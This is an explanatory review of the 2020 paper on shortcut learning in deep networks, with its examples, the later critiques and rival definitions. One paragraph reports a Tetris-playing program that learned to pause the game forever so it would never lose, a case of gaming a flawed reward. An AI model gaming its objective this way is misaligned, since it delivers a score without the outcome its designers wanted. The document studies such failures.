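# "Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" (Geirhos et al., 2020): the framework and its claims

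## What the paper counts as a shortcut

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a learning system to solve a task by a rule that works on familiar examples and breaks down when conditions change. An image classifier may recognise cows by the grass under them, for instance, and so do well on ordinary photographs and fail on a cow at the beach. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argued that many well-known failures of deep learning are cases of this one problem. (Deep learning means training neural networks of many layers, programs that fit a very large number of numerical weights to examples.)

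The seven authors, from Tübingen and Toronto, posted a preprint in April 2020. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the final version that November as a Perspective, a format for argument and overview. The paper's only original experiment is a toy example, so most of its evidence comes from other people's studies. The published version ends with five recommendations for researchers: treat failures in separate fields as one problem, interpret results carefully before crediting a machine with a high-level ability, routinely test models on data unlike the training data, find out what makes a solution easy to learn, and ask whether anyone should solve the task at all. The preprint included only the first four.

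The paper's definition of a shortcut relies on a few terms from machine learning. A classifier takes an input, say a photograph, and returns a label, say "cow". A trained model's decision rule is the mapping from inputs to labels that it implements. A feature is any property of the input that a decision rule can use, such as an object's shape or its place in the picture. Developers fit the model to a training set of examples with known labels, then test it on examples outside that set. They usually get both sets by splitting one pool of data at random, so any given kind of picture is about as likely to appear in one as in the other. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), so this is called an i.i.d. test. In an out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) test, the examples differ systematically from the training data. For example, a developer might train a model on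 cows in meadows and test it on cows on beaches.

### Stars and moons

In a toy experiment, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small, fully connected three-layer network to tell pictures of a star from pictures of a moon. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. In an out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) test, where location no longer went with category, its accuracy fell to random guessing because it had learned to use the objects' location and ignore their shape.

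Shape and location both predict the label in the training data, so nothing there could have shown the network that people expect it to use shape. *Shortcuts*, a popular account by three of the paper's authors published in The Gradient the same year, calls both valid solutions under the training set-up. The result also depends on the type of network. According to a footnote in the preprint, a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position, could not have taken this shortcut.

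Geirhos et al. use this example to sort decision rules into four nested sets. The outermost set contains every possible rule, and most of these are useless. For example, a rule that answers "star" whenever it finds a white pixel fails even on the training pictures, because moons contain white pixels too. The second set contains the training solutions, which classify the training set correctly. Some of these overfit, meaning that they fit only the particular pictures in the training set, as a lookup table would, and fail on new pictures of the same kind. The third set contains the rules that also pass the i.i.d. test. In the toy problem, these include at least three rules, which classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. No i.i.d. test can tell these three apart. The innermost set is the intended solution, the rule the designers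 wanted, which also works on all "relevant" o.o.d. tests. A shortcut is a rule that passes the i.i.d. test but fails an o.o.d. test that the intended solution passes.

Developers can catch an overfitted model by testing it on a random held-out test set. A model that relies on a shortcut will score well on that same set, so detecting the shortcut requires a different check.

Geirhos and colleagues define all this in words and a diagram. In simple notation (a restatement, not theirs), let P be the distribution of the training data, Q a shifted distribution, f the learned rule and f* the intended one, and let err stand for the share of mistakes a rule makes on new examples. Then f is a shortcut relative to Q if

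err_P(f) is low, err_Q(f) is high, and err_Q(f*) is low.

The last condition rules out unfair tests. For example, an animal classifier will fail on white noise, but so would any other rule, because white noise has no correct answer.

Because the definition includes Q, the same rule can be a shortcut under one test and a sound solution under another. The table shows this for the toy problem. Its accuracies are idealised, not measured, and are based on equal numbers of stars and moons and on rules that do exactly what their names suggest.

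| Decision rule | Training set | i.i.d. test | Location varies | Size varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Star" if any pixel is white | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Lookup table of training pictures | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Location | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Number of white pixels | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Shape | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The location rule fails when location varies. The pixel-counting rule makes no mistakes on that test and fails only when size varies. A developer who ran only the location test could not tell whether a model was counting pixels or using shape, so passing a test rules out only the shortcuts that the test exposes.

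A failure is ambiguous too. A network that classifies by shape might still fail on badly blurred pictures that people can read, and the definition as it stands would call its rule a shortcut. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) use a stricter criterion in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, which studies robots that act on camera images and a written instruction. In training, each of two tasks has its own camera viewpoint; in the o.o.d. test, the experimenters swap the viewpoints. The intended policy chooses an action from the instruction and the relevant parts of the scene, while the shortcut policy uses the viewpoint instead of the instruction. Gerigk and colleagues count a shortcut only when the robot attempts the task that matches the viewpoint. Failing at the instructed task does not count towards the shortcut rate.

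### A pneumonia classifier at three hospitals

Geirhos and colleagues open their paper with several examples, including one from medicine. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai films, compared with 1.2 per cent of those from NIH and 1.0 per cent of those from Indiana. They trained a convolutional network on the NIH and Mount Sinai films together and scored it by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random film with pneumonia above a random film without it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

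On new films from the two familiar hospitals the model reached 0.931. On films from Indiana it reached 0.815.

A model could get much of the higher score without using any information about the lungs. A rule that ignored the image and ranked films only by how common pneumonia was at their hospital scored 0.861 on the pooled test. To exploit this difference in pneumonia rates, a model must identify the hospital from the film, which is easy. A separate network that Zech and colleagues trained to do this was correct for 99.95 per cent of NIH films and 99.98 per cent of Mount Sinai films. It used a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but it did not need the token, because on average about 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH film were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent certainty.

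Overfitting does not explain the drop, because every score comes from held-out films. The best evidence that the pneumonia model used the hospital is a further experiment by Zech and colleagues, who drew 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between them. When 5 per cent of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, a model trained on the sample scored 0.739 on familiar hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at NIH, the hospital predicted the disease better and the model relied on it more, so the familiar score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641.

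Retellings of the case overstate what the data show. Geirhos and colleagues write that the classifier managed its predictions "without learning much about pneumonia at all", and The Gradient says that it "only looked at token types". Yet the pooled model still scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai films alone and 0.733 on NIH films alone, where recognizing the hospital could not help because every film came from the same one. Its score in Indiana is no worse than either. The model seems to have combined the hospital with something that varies among films from the same hospital, and to have lost only the hospital's contribution when tested in Indiana.

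That something may not be the lungs. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency-department X-rays without error, and the two groups have different rates of pneumonia (41.1 against 32.8 per cent). The Indiana figure is also uncertain, since it is based on only 39 X-rays with pneumonia and has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.745 to 0.885. Still, the case shows that the taxonomy is imprecise, because it sorts whole rules into sets when a real model's rule can rely partly on a shortcut feature.

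Zech and colleagues also describe a problem that a test at a new hospital might never reveal. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so X-rays of collapsed lungs often show one, and a model may learn to detect the tube. Because this treatment is common, such a model could do well at many hospitals but miss untreated patients who have just arrived in the emergency department. Whether relying on the tube is a shortcut depends on whether Q contains data from other hospitals or from other stages of the illness.

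### Who decides what is intended

Geirhos and colleagues concede that the choice of intended rule is "clearly in the eye of the beholder". They say it need not be the rule humans use, since designers may want to improve on human performance in medical or safety-critical work. They also think the intended solution to complex problems is mostly impossible to formalise, which is why people use machine learning to estimate it from examples.

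This is a smaller problem than it sounds, because a tester needs the right answers on Q to apply the definition but doesn't need to write out f*. For example, people agree that a cow on a beach is a cow, even though nobody can specify what makes something a cow.

Choosing Q, the distributions to which a rule should generalise, is harder. For *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (2024), Bell and Wang read 287 papers to see on what grounds researchers call a correlation spurious. The most common ground was generalisation to new data (44 per cent of papers), followed by relevance to the task (36 per cent), harm (28 per cent) and likeness to human judgement (18 per cent). Some papers used more than one. Bell and Wang found that researchers who appeal to generalisation rarely specify the distributions they mean, and they cite the phrase "real-world scenarios" in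 Geirhos et al. as an example. No rule can generalise to every distribution, because any correlation fails to hold in some distribution.

Only 4 per cent of those papers used the definition statisticians would give, that a correlation is spurious if it is not causal. That definition does not pick out shortcuts. For example, the range of the tides correlates with the brightness of the night because both depend on the moon. Neither causes the other, but one reliably predicts the other as long as the moon's orbit doesn't change.

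Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, agree that the description by Geirhos and colleagues captures the essence of a shortcut but call it "insufficient" for relating the many terms in use. They start with the features that are relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A correlation between any other feature and the label is spurious, and a shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. Data can therefore contain a spurious correlation that a model doesn't use. Steinmann and colleagues also separate correlations by origin. Waterbirds spend more time near water, so the correlation between bird and background exists in the world. If only the waterbird photographs in a collection carry a photographer's signature, the correlation between signature and bird comes from the sampling. Better sampling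 would remove the correlation with the signature but not the one with the background.

The hospital case combines a fact about the world with a difference in labelling. Most Mount Sinai films came from inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department, and the software that labelled those films also counted pneumonia more liberally than the labelling at the other sites did.

Under this definition, a rule can count as a shortcut before it has failed any test, and even if the correlation behind it is perfect in the data. But someone has to specify which features are relevant, which amounts to specifying the intended solution. Steinmann and colleagues' own example shows this. If the task is changed to sorting the same bird pictures by habitat, the background becomes relevant and the bird's features become spurious.

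Bellamy, Hernán and Beam (2022), in *A structural characterization of shortcut features for prediction*, define shortcuts by cause and effect instead. In their diagrams, arrows run from causes to effects, and two variables joined by an "open" path are expected to be statistically associated. A feature is a shortcut feature if at least one open path links it to the label in training but is no longer open in deployment. In their example, a model is trained to diagnose COVID-19 from X-rays taken at four hospitals. The disease affects the lungs at any hospital, so that path stays open. The disease also affects which hospital admits the patient, and the hospital determines the watermark on the X-ray. That path is absent at a fifth hospital that uses no watermark, so the watermark is a shortcut feature.

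This scheme can explain why a rule will fail, even before anyone has test data from the fifth hospital. It requires expert knowledge of the causes and a stated set of deployment settings, and the classification changes with the settings. Bellamy and colleagues call their scheme qualitative and informal because they do not say how much a path may change and still count as the same. They advise developers to remove shortcut features before training, for instance by cropping out the watermarks. The pneumonia study suggests that this may achieve little when most regions of an X-ray show which hospital it came from.

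On this account, a correlation is a shortcut if the path behind it fails to hold in new settings. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, summarise the distinction as one between causal and non-causal correlations, but in the COVID-19 diagram the watermark is as much an effect of the disease as the state of the lungs is. They say that the field still lacks a unified formal definition and offer their own, which compares two features by how a model treats pairs of examples on which the features conflict. Assuming that the task has a core feature that matches the label exactly, they prove that any model with an accuracy above zero and below one has at least one shortcut feature relative to that core feature. Their definition is so broad that finding a shortcut in such a model is no longer informative.

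A narrower proposal uses conditional independence. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, split the input into a core part c and a spurious part s. Given the core part, the spurious part still carries information about the label y during training and carries none in deployment:

- in training, P(y | c, s) differs from P(y | c);
- in deployment, P(y | c, s) equals P(y | c).

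A model that relies on s has learned a shortcut. This definition makes the idea a precise claim about two distributions, once someone has named them and made the split. It fits the pneumonia case, where the lungs on a film do not fully determine the label and the hospital adds information, except when every film comes from Indiana. Taken literally, though, it excludes the stars and moons example, where the network relied on location. Shape fully determines the label in that training set, so location adds no information once the shape is known, and the first condition fails.

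Tanaka and colleagues study a problem where mathematics, rather than taste, separates shortcuts from intended solutions. They use numerical features of a mathematical function to predict which of two optimisation algorithms will do better on it. Both algorithms use only the order of the function's values, so stretching the values without changing their order affects neither the search nor the correct prediction. A model trained on all the features scored an R² of 0.85 on the original functions (1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average) and 0.23 on stretched ones. A model restricted to features that the stretching cannot alter scored 0.45 on both. Someone must still decide whether stretched functions will turn up in use. If only the original kind does, the model with the shortcut is better.

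## Why networks learn shortcuts

Geirhos and colleagues trace shortcuts to the data and to the way networks learn from it. The data must contain a shortcut opportunity, a regularity that lets a model solve the task in an unintended way, such as the grass in most photographs of cows. A network that relies on such scenery can label an empty green hillside a "herd of grazing sheep".

Collecting more photographs rarely removes the shortcut opportunity, because cows spend most of their time on grass. Such opportunities can be as obvious as the grass or as subtle as fine pixel patterns that people can barely see. People also use context, and recognise objects faster in their usual surroundings, but they cope much better than networks when the context is missing.

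The other half of the explanation is discriminative learning, which trains a model only to tell classes apart. The model doesn't have to represent what a cow looks like. If grass separates the cows from the other animals in the training set, a rule based on grass already has low error, and also using horns or legs would reduce that error very little. Some networks rely on a single informative pixel and ignore everything else, much as animals that have learned one signal for food sometimes fail to learn a second.

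### Four sources of inductive bias

Several rules often fit the training data equally well. Which one a network learns depends on its inductive bias, the assumptions that make some solutions easier to learn than others. Geirhos and colleagues list four sources of this bias: architecture, training data, loss function and optimisation.

The stars and moons example shows how architecture affects shortcut learning. A fully connected network has a separate weight for every pixel, so it can easily represent a rule such as "bright pixels at the top right mean star". A convolutional network's filters respond to a star in the same way wherever it appears. Many of these networks then average those responses over the whole picture, which discards the location. Without the averaging, the responses keep their positions, and a final layer with a separate weight for each position could still learn the location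 rule. The preprint's footnote rules out this shortcut for convolutional networks, but that is true only of some designs. Elsewhere, the paper makes the safer claim that convolutions make location harder to use.

Changing the training data can block a particular shortcut. For example, repainting the training pictures in random styles makes their textures uninformative, so a network trained on them relies more on shape. Training reduces a measure of error called the loss function. Under the usual choice, cross-entropy, a network that already classifies its examples confidently from one simple feature has little error left to reduce, so training does little to teach it another. During optimisation, the procedure that adjusts the weights, large adjustments favour simple patterns that many examples share, while small ones make it easier to learn complex patterns and memorise individual examples.

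### A common cause

Geirhos and colleagues argue that this mechanism connects failures in fields that rarely share findings. One of their examples is BERT, a widely used language model, which had to pick the correct line of argument in a reasoning test. It could beat chance by detecting words such as "not", and it fell to chance when researchers removed such cues. These words play the same role as the grass in the cow example.

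The paper's examples also include a hiring tool that Amazon trained on past recruitment decisions. The tool favoured men, and removing applicants' names did not help, because it could infer gender from other details such as the name of a women's college. The paper links "some—but not all" problems of unfair decision-making to shortcuts. It also attributes adversarial examples "at least partly" to shortcut learning. These are tiny changes to an image that people cannot see but that completely change a network's answer. Such changes can alter faint patterns that do predict the label in the training data.

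The hiring example fits the paper's definition of a shortcut poorly. Under that definition, the intended solution passes the i.i.d. test. But if past recruiters favoured men, a fair rule's predictions would differ from many of their recorded decisions, so it would score worse on that test than the biased rule. The fault would then be in the labels, and choosing a different rule that fits them equally well would not correct it.

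Another of the paper's examples, a program that learned to pause Tetris so that it would never lose, has a similar problem. The designers rewarded the wrong thing, but the program's rule generalises perfectly, because pausing works just as well in a new game as in an old one. In all these cases, a system scored well without doing what people wanted. The more specific explanation, a correlated feature combined with discriminative training, covers the cows, the pneumonia classifier and BERT.

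### What makes a solution easy

The paper's strongest statement about the mechanism is that networks "always learn the easiest possible solution to a problem". This statement can never be false if the only evidence that a solution is easy is that a network learned it. Testing it requires a measure of ease that does not depend on what the network learns. Geirhos and colleagues partly recognize this problem, since they also recommend research into what makes a solution easy.

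In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) built artificial datasets in which each example has one of two labels and two hidden features, a core feature and a potential shortcut. A feature's predictivity is the share of examples whose label it gives correctly, and its availability is how easily a model can extract it. They set availability before training, either by scaling a feature up or down in the input or by applying layers of nonlinear transformation to it.

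They then compared each trained model with the statistically optimal classifier:

shortcut bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the optimal classifier.

Reliance here means how closely a classifier's decisions follow the shortcut feature, minus how closely they follow the core feature. The subtraction is necessary because even the best classifier may use the shortcut to some extent when both features are informative but imperfect. A positive score therefore means that the model uses the shortcut more than the statistics justify.

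When both features were right 90 per cent of the time, networks relied more on the more available one, the shortcut. With a large enough gap in availability, they did so even when the shortcut was less predictive. In one set of runs, the shortcut was right 85 per cent of the time and scaled 64 times as strongly as the core feature, and the bias toward it grew with the number of layers. Networks with linear units, whose output is a weighted sum of their inputs, had almost no bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce one.

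Hermann and colleagues also derived the trade-off mathematically for very wide two-layer networks. In their analysis, a feature's availability is its scaling, a, and its predictivity increases with μ, the distance of its class averages from zero. A network with the common ReLU units, which turn negative values into zero, is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product a × μ. Availability has no such effect in a linear network. The proof assumes that examples vary little within each class and approximates the exact formula for ReLU networks.

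This helps explain the example of cows on grass, because backgrounds usually fill more of a picture than the objects in front of them. In one experiment, an 18-layer convolutional network could classify images by the colour of a circle or the colour of a square. It relied more on the larger shape's colour, even when that colour was less reliable. On Waterbirds, a benchmark of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, the same architecture used the background more than an optimal classifier would. It recognised birds on mismatched backgrounds better when the experimenters enlarged the bird or removed the background's colour.

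The experiments support the claim that networks tend to rely on available features more than the features' predictivity warrants. A network can rely on a less predictive feature if it is much more available. When the difference in availability is small, the network can rely on the better predictor instead, so it does not always prefer the more available feature.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, add that linear networks can also come to depend on shortcuts when most training examples contain them. Their tool is the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one example changes a network's output on another. It splits the output into components that the network learns at different speeds. In a linear network, components tied to large clusters of examples are learned fastest. In the simplest case, where the clusters' averages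 point in unrelated directions, the final weight on a cluster's component is

w = πm / (v + πm²),

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m the distance of its average from the origin, and v the average variance within clusters. If v is zero, the cluster's share cancels out and its size makes no difference. Suppose instead that v is 0.1 and m is 1. A cluster with 47.5 per cent of the data then gets a weight of 0.83, and one with 2.5 per cent gets 0.20.

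This is consistent with the finding that linear models are nearly unbiased. The formula gives the linear function with the lowest average squared error on the lopsided data, whereas Hermann and colleagues count as bias only reliance beyond the optimum. A linear network can therefore depend heavily on a shortcut because doing so lowers its error on the training data.

Lim and colleagues also question whether networks learn shortcuts because the cross-entropy loss pushes them to separate the classes by as wide a margin as possible, as earlier work had claimed. They show that a linear network trained with a strong penalty on large outputs, which limits the margin, learns the same decision boundary as one trained on squared error, and that this boundary still favours the shortcut.

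Finally, they measured availability in real photographs by how closely a labelling matches the components that a network learns fastest. On Waterbirds and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the shortcut labelling was more available than the correct one. But they had chosen the shortcut labelling by inspecting the network's predictions, so the result shows that what the network learned was easy by their measure, not that the measure can predict a shortcut in advance.

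### The dispute over texture

The 2020 paper illustrates discriminative learning with a picture of a cat that has an elephant's skin. Standard networks call it an elephant, which the paper takes as evidence that they rely on texture and largely ignore overall shape. The picture comes from an experiment by Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. (ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and CNNs are convolutional networks.)

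Geirhos et al. (2019) used style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another, to make 1,280 images that combined the shape of one category with the texture of another. The source pictures came from 16 categories, and all four networks in the study had classified them correctly. Human observers saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 category icons, with instructions that favoured neither shape nor texture. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 per cent of the time. ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer convolutional network, did so 22.1 per cent of the time, and the other three networks ranged from 17.2 to 42.9 per cent.

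When Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet repainted in the styles of random paintings, its share of shape answers rose to 81 per cent, so the architecture does not force the network to rely on texture. They also tested a network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels. Its top five guesses included the right label for 70 per cent of pictures when it was trained and tested on ordinary ImageNet, but only 10 per cent when it was trained and tested on the repainted version. Small local patterns are therefore a shortcut opportunity in ImageNet, whether or not a full-sized network uses them.

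Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the design of the cue-conflict images. Style transfer carried over colour and pieces of shape along with the texture. It also covered the background, so the texture filled more of the image than the shape did. The icons that people clicked on showed outlines of objects, which may have biased their answers towards shape. More generally, a network may rely on a cue in a conflict image because the cue is conspicuous, even if the network does not need it on ordinary pictures.

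They therefore suppressed one kind of information at a time and measured how much of its original accuracy each network kept. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into squares and shuffled them, using a 3 by 3 grid for global shape and a 6 by 6 grid for local shape. To reduce texture, they applied a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges. Twenty people took the same test.

| Accuracy kept after suppressing | ResNet-50, standard training | ResNet-50, modern training | Humans |
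|---|---|---|---|
| Global shape | 83% | 94% | 97% |
| Local shape | 28% | 62% | 76% |
| Texture | 80% | 87% | 98% |
| Colour | 92% | 95% | 100% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. But the figures of 80 and 28 per cent are not directly comparable, because the treatments differ in strength. By the study's own measures, a smoothing filter nearly identical to the one used left about 52 per cent of the texture in place, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left only about 18 per cent of the shape. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that suppression reduces a feature without removing it, and that shuffling adds artificial edges. Still, shuffling leaves texture almost intact inside each square, so a network that merely counted textures should have kept far more than 28 per cent of its accuracy.

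Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise both the cue-conflict test and Burgert and colleagues' method. People agreed poorly about which textures the cue-conflict images showed, scoring 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The usual cue-conflict score is also a ratio, so a model that recognises 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures scores the same as one that recognises 80 and 20 per cent. Kim, Lee and colleagues say that Burgert and colleagues' method does not fully account for low-level texture and still depends on a relative measure. On their own benchmark, ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49, where 0.5 means no preference, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images.

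That benchmark uses purified images of shapes and textures from categories that each cue identifies well. It measures how well a network can use each cue when the cue is clear, not which cue decides the answer when the two disagree. Cases of disagreement are what matter for shortcut learning, and the earlier experiment tested them with flawed images.

The dispute weakens the 2020 paper's best-known example and shows that texture bias is not a fixed property of convolutional networks. When local shape was suppressed, ResNet-50 kept 62 per cent of its accuracy with a modern training recipe and 28 per cent with the standard one. The type of data also matters, since models trained on satellite images relied more on texture and several trained on medical images relied more on colour. The wider argument about shortcuts does not depend on texture, because the pneumonia classifier and the Waterbirds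 experiments provide separate evidence for it. Even in the suppression test, the standard network relied on local detail much more than people did.

### Is discriminative learning to blame?

Replacing discriminative training is one way to test the other half of the paper's explanation. A discriminative classifier estimates p(y | x), the probability of a label y given an input x. A generative classifier learns p(x | y), the probability of an input given its label, and chooses the label that maximizes p(x | y) × p(y). It has to represent the bird as well as the water to model whole pictures of waterbirds.

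Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, built classifiers from modern generative models. For images, they used a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures. They added noise to a test image, had the model predict that noise under each possible label, and chose the label with the smallest error. For text, they chose the label under which a language model assigned the whole passage the highest probability.

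They compared these classifiers with standard ones on five benchmarks. The table gives percentage accuracy, first on data like the training data and then on shifted data. For Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, the shifted score is the accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy, such as waterbirds on land. For Camelyon, it is the accuracy on data from a new hospital, and for FMoW, the accuracy in the worst-scoring region in a later period.

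| Benchmark | Standard, familiar data | Generative, familiar data | Standard, shifted | Generative, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 96.8 | 32.2 | 79.4 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 92.4 | 91.2 | 50.5 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon (tissue slides) | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1 | 62.8 | 27.5 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 90.6 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 61.4 |

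The generative classifiers did better than standard ones under every shift, but on CivilComments they scored almost eleven points lower on familiar data. The image models also differ in several ways, including size. The generative model has 395 million parameters (adjustable weights), while ResNet-50 has 26 million. Size is unlikely to explain the improvement, though, because larger standard networks did no better on Waterbirds.

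A further experiment on CivilComments isolates the effect of the training objective by using models of the same architecture and size. The discriminative version scored 35.7 per cent on the worst group and the generative version 61.4 per cent. A model trained to predict both the text and the label, without making the text depend on the label, scored 35.4 per cent. The improvement therefore came from classifying by how well each label accounts for the whole text, not from learning to generate text alone.

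Li and colleagues also tracked the gradient, which determines how training changes the weights. On examples where the shortcut worked, the gradient quickly shrank almost to zero in the discriminative model but not in the generative one. The shrinkage in the discriminative model is the early stopping that the 2020 paper attributes to cross-entropy.

Generative training is not a general solution to shortcut learning. In a simplified mathematical setting, making the core feature noisier was enough to make the generative method perform worse than the discriminative one on both familiar and shifted data. Li and colleagues also say that their classifiers, especially the diffusion-based ones, require too much computation to be practical.

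### Learned but underused features

A network that classifies birds by their background may still have learned to recognise the birds themselves. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this on Waterbirds with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. In their main training set, 95 per cent of the birds appeared on the matching background. The network's worst-group accuracy was 73.8 per cent on the ordinary test images and 93.7 per cent with the background replaced by plain grey. When every training bird had the matching background, the figures were 38.4 and 94 per cent. In both cases the network had learned to identify the birds but gave the background too much weight.

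Kirichenko and colleagues therefore kept all the layers that extract features and retrained only the last one, which combines those features into a decision, on a small dataset in which the type of bird was unrelated to the background. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) repeated the procedure in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 72.9 to 92.6 per cent.

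Li and colleagues trained every model from scratch to keep the comparison fair. Their generative classifier reached 79.4 per cent accuracy on the worst group, while their standard network reached only 32.2 per cent. But ordinary discriminative training that starts from an ImageNet network comes close to the generative result, and retraining the last layer surpasses it. The retraining, though, needs examples labelled by background, so someone must already know the shortcut. When Li and colleagues balanced the data only by type of bird, again without ImageNet training, accuracy on the worst group was still only 31.6 per cent.

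Prior training on ImageNet might have supplied the bird features, so Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on pictures with a simple image in the top half and a harder one below. When the simple half predicted the label perfectly, the networks misclassified every example in the worst group, where the two halves disagreed. Yet a new last layer could often recover the harder feature. But for handwritten digits above photographs of cars and trucks, the pairing with the largest gap in difficulty, it could do so only if the digit sometimes predicted the wrong label in training.

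"Learning the easiest solution" can mean that a network never extracts the harder feature, or that it extracts the feature but gives it too little weight. The 2020 paper's account of discriminative learning does not separate these cases, although the second is easier to fix.

Even that remedy can be incomplete. Le and colleagues applied it to photographs of skin lesions, where nearly half the benign cases showed a coloured patch stuck to the skin and no malignant case did. Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch rose from 64.4 to 85.8 per cent, but accuracy on benign lesions without one fell from 94.3 to 77.7 per cent. Reweighting cannot separate two features that share a unit. Maps of the network's activity suggested that some units it still used responded to the lesion when it appeared alone and to the patch when both were present, though Le and colleagues caution that such maps may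 be inaccurate.

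## What a high score shows about ability: the comparison with animals and students

A network can score well on a test of bird recognition by using the background, so you can't tell from the score alone whether it has learned to recognise birds. Psychologists who study animals have faced the same problem for more than a century. Geirhos and colleagues take examples from that work and from research on students, and they adapt a rule from animal psychology for deciding when a score is evidence of an ability.

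### The rats and Clever Hans

In Geirhos and colleagues' main animal example, rats found their way through a maze by smelling the coloured paint. They had appeared to be telling apart small differences in colour, which was surprising because rats have crude colour vision at best. Once the experimenters controlled for smell, the rats could no longer tell the colours apart.

Readers can't check this story, because its only source is a private communication from Nicholas Rawlins. According to a footnote in the preprint, Rawlins told it to one of the authors in the early 1990s and confirmed it by email in 2019. The paper doesn't give the number of rats or their error rates, or explain how the experimenters removed the smell.

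Clever Hans is a much better documented case, though the paper only names it in a list of earlier terms for related problems. Hans was a horse in Berlin whose owner, the schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten, had taught him to answer questions by tapping a hoof. He seemed able to read, add and name musical notes. Pfungst, in *Clever Hans* (1911), reported tests in which the questioner knew the answer only some of the time. For the sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst another, so only Hans could know the total.

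| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 98% of 42 tests | 8% of 49 tests |
| Finding a named word in a row of placards | 100% of 14 tests | 0% of 12 tests |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 94% of 31 tests | 10% of 31 tests |

Pfungst then put large blinders on the horse. Hans answered correctly in 89 per cent of the tests when he could still see the questioner and in 6 per cent when he could not. He took his cues from the questioner's head. People leaned forward slightly after asking a question, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they gave a tiny upward jerk without knowing it, and he stopped. Pfungst did not need to ask the question, as long as he had the number in mind.

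In earlier tests Hans wore smaller blinders, and in 39 of 108 tests nobody could be sure whether he had seen over the edge. He got 72 per cent of those 39 right. An experimenter who grouped these with the tests in which he could not see would have found about half the answers correct and wrongly concluded that the horse did not need to see anyone. An animal can therefore seem to have an ability it lacks if a control removes only part of a cue.

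Hans got the answer from the questioner during the test, whereas an image classifier gets only the image and has to exploit a regularity that its training and test data share. His method therefore worked for any question whose answer the questioner knew. Hans and a network differ less in how they learn. Hans received bread or carrots for correct answers, and a 1904 newspaper account quoted in Pfungst's book concluded that he had picked up the signs during von Osten's lessons. The rats are still the closer match to a network, because the smell was part of the maze and was there on every run.

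### Blocking and surface learning

Animals can also ignore a useful signal. An experimenter first teaches an animal that a flash of light means food, then presents the flash and a tone together before the food arrives. The tone now predicts food as reliably as the flash does, yet the animal sometimes fails to respond when it hears the tone alone. Psychologists call this the blocking effect. A common explanation is that animals learn when something surprises them, and the flash already leads them to expect the food.

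Geirhos and colleagues compare blocking with networks that rely on a single informative pixel. The comparison fits their account of cross-entropy, under which a network has little more to learn once it is confident. But blocking requires the animal to learn about the flash before it hears the tone. A network usually sees the cows and the grass in the same pictures from the start, so blocking cannot explain why it learns the grass more readily.

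In an invented example from education, Alice has spent weeks reading about Hannibal, and her exam asks whether he had 19, 34 or 40 elephants. Bob, who learned only dates and numbers the night before, does better. Education researchers call Bob's approach surface learning. They call an approach that aims at understanding "deep", in a sense unrelated to deep networks.

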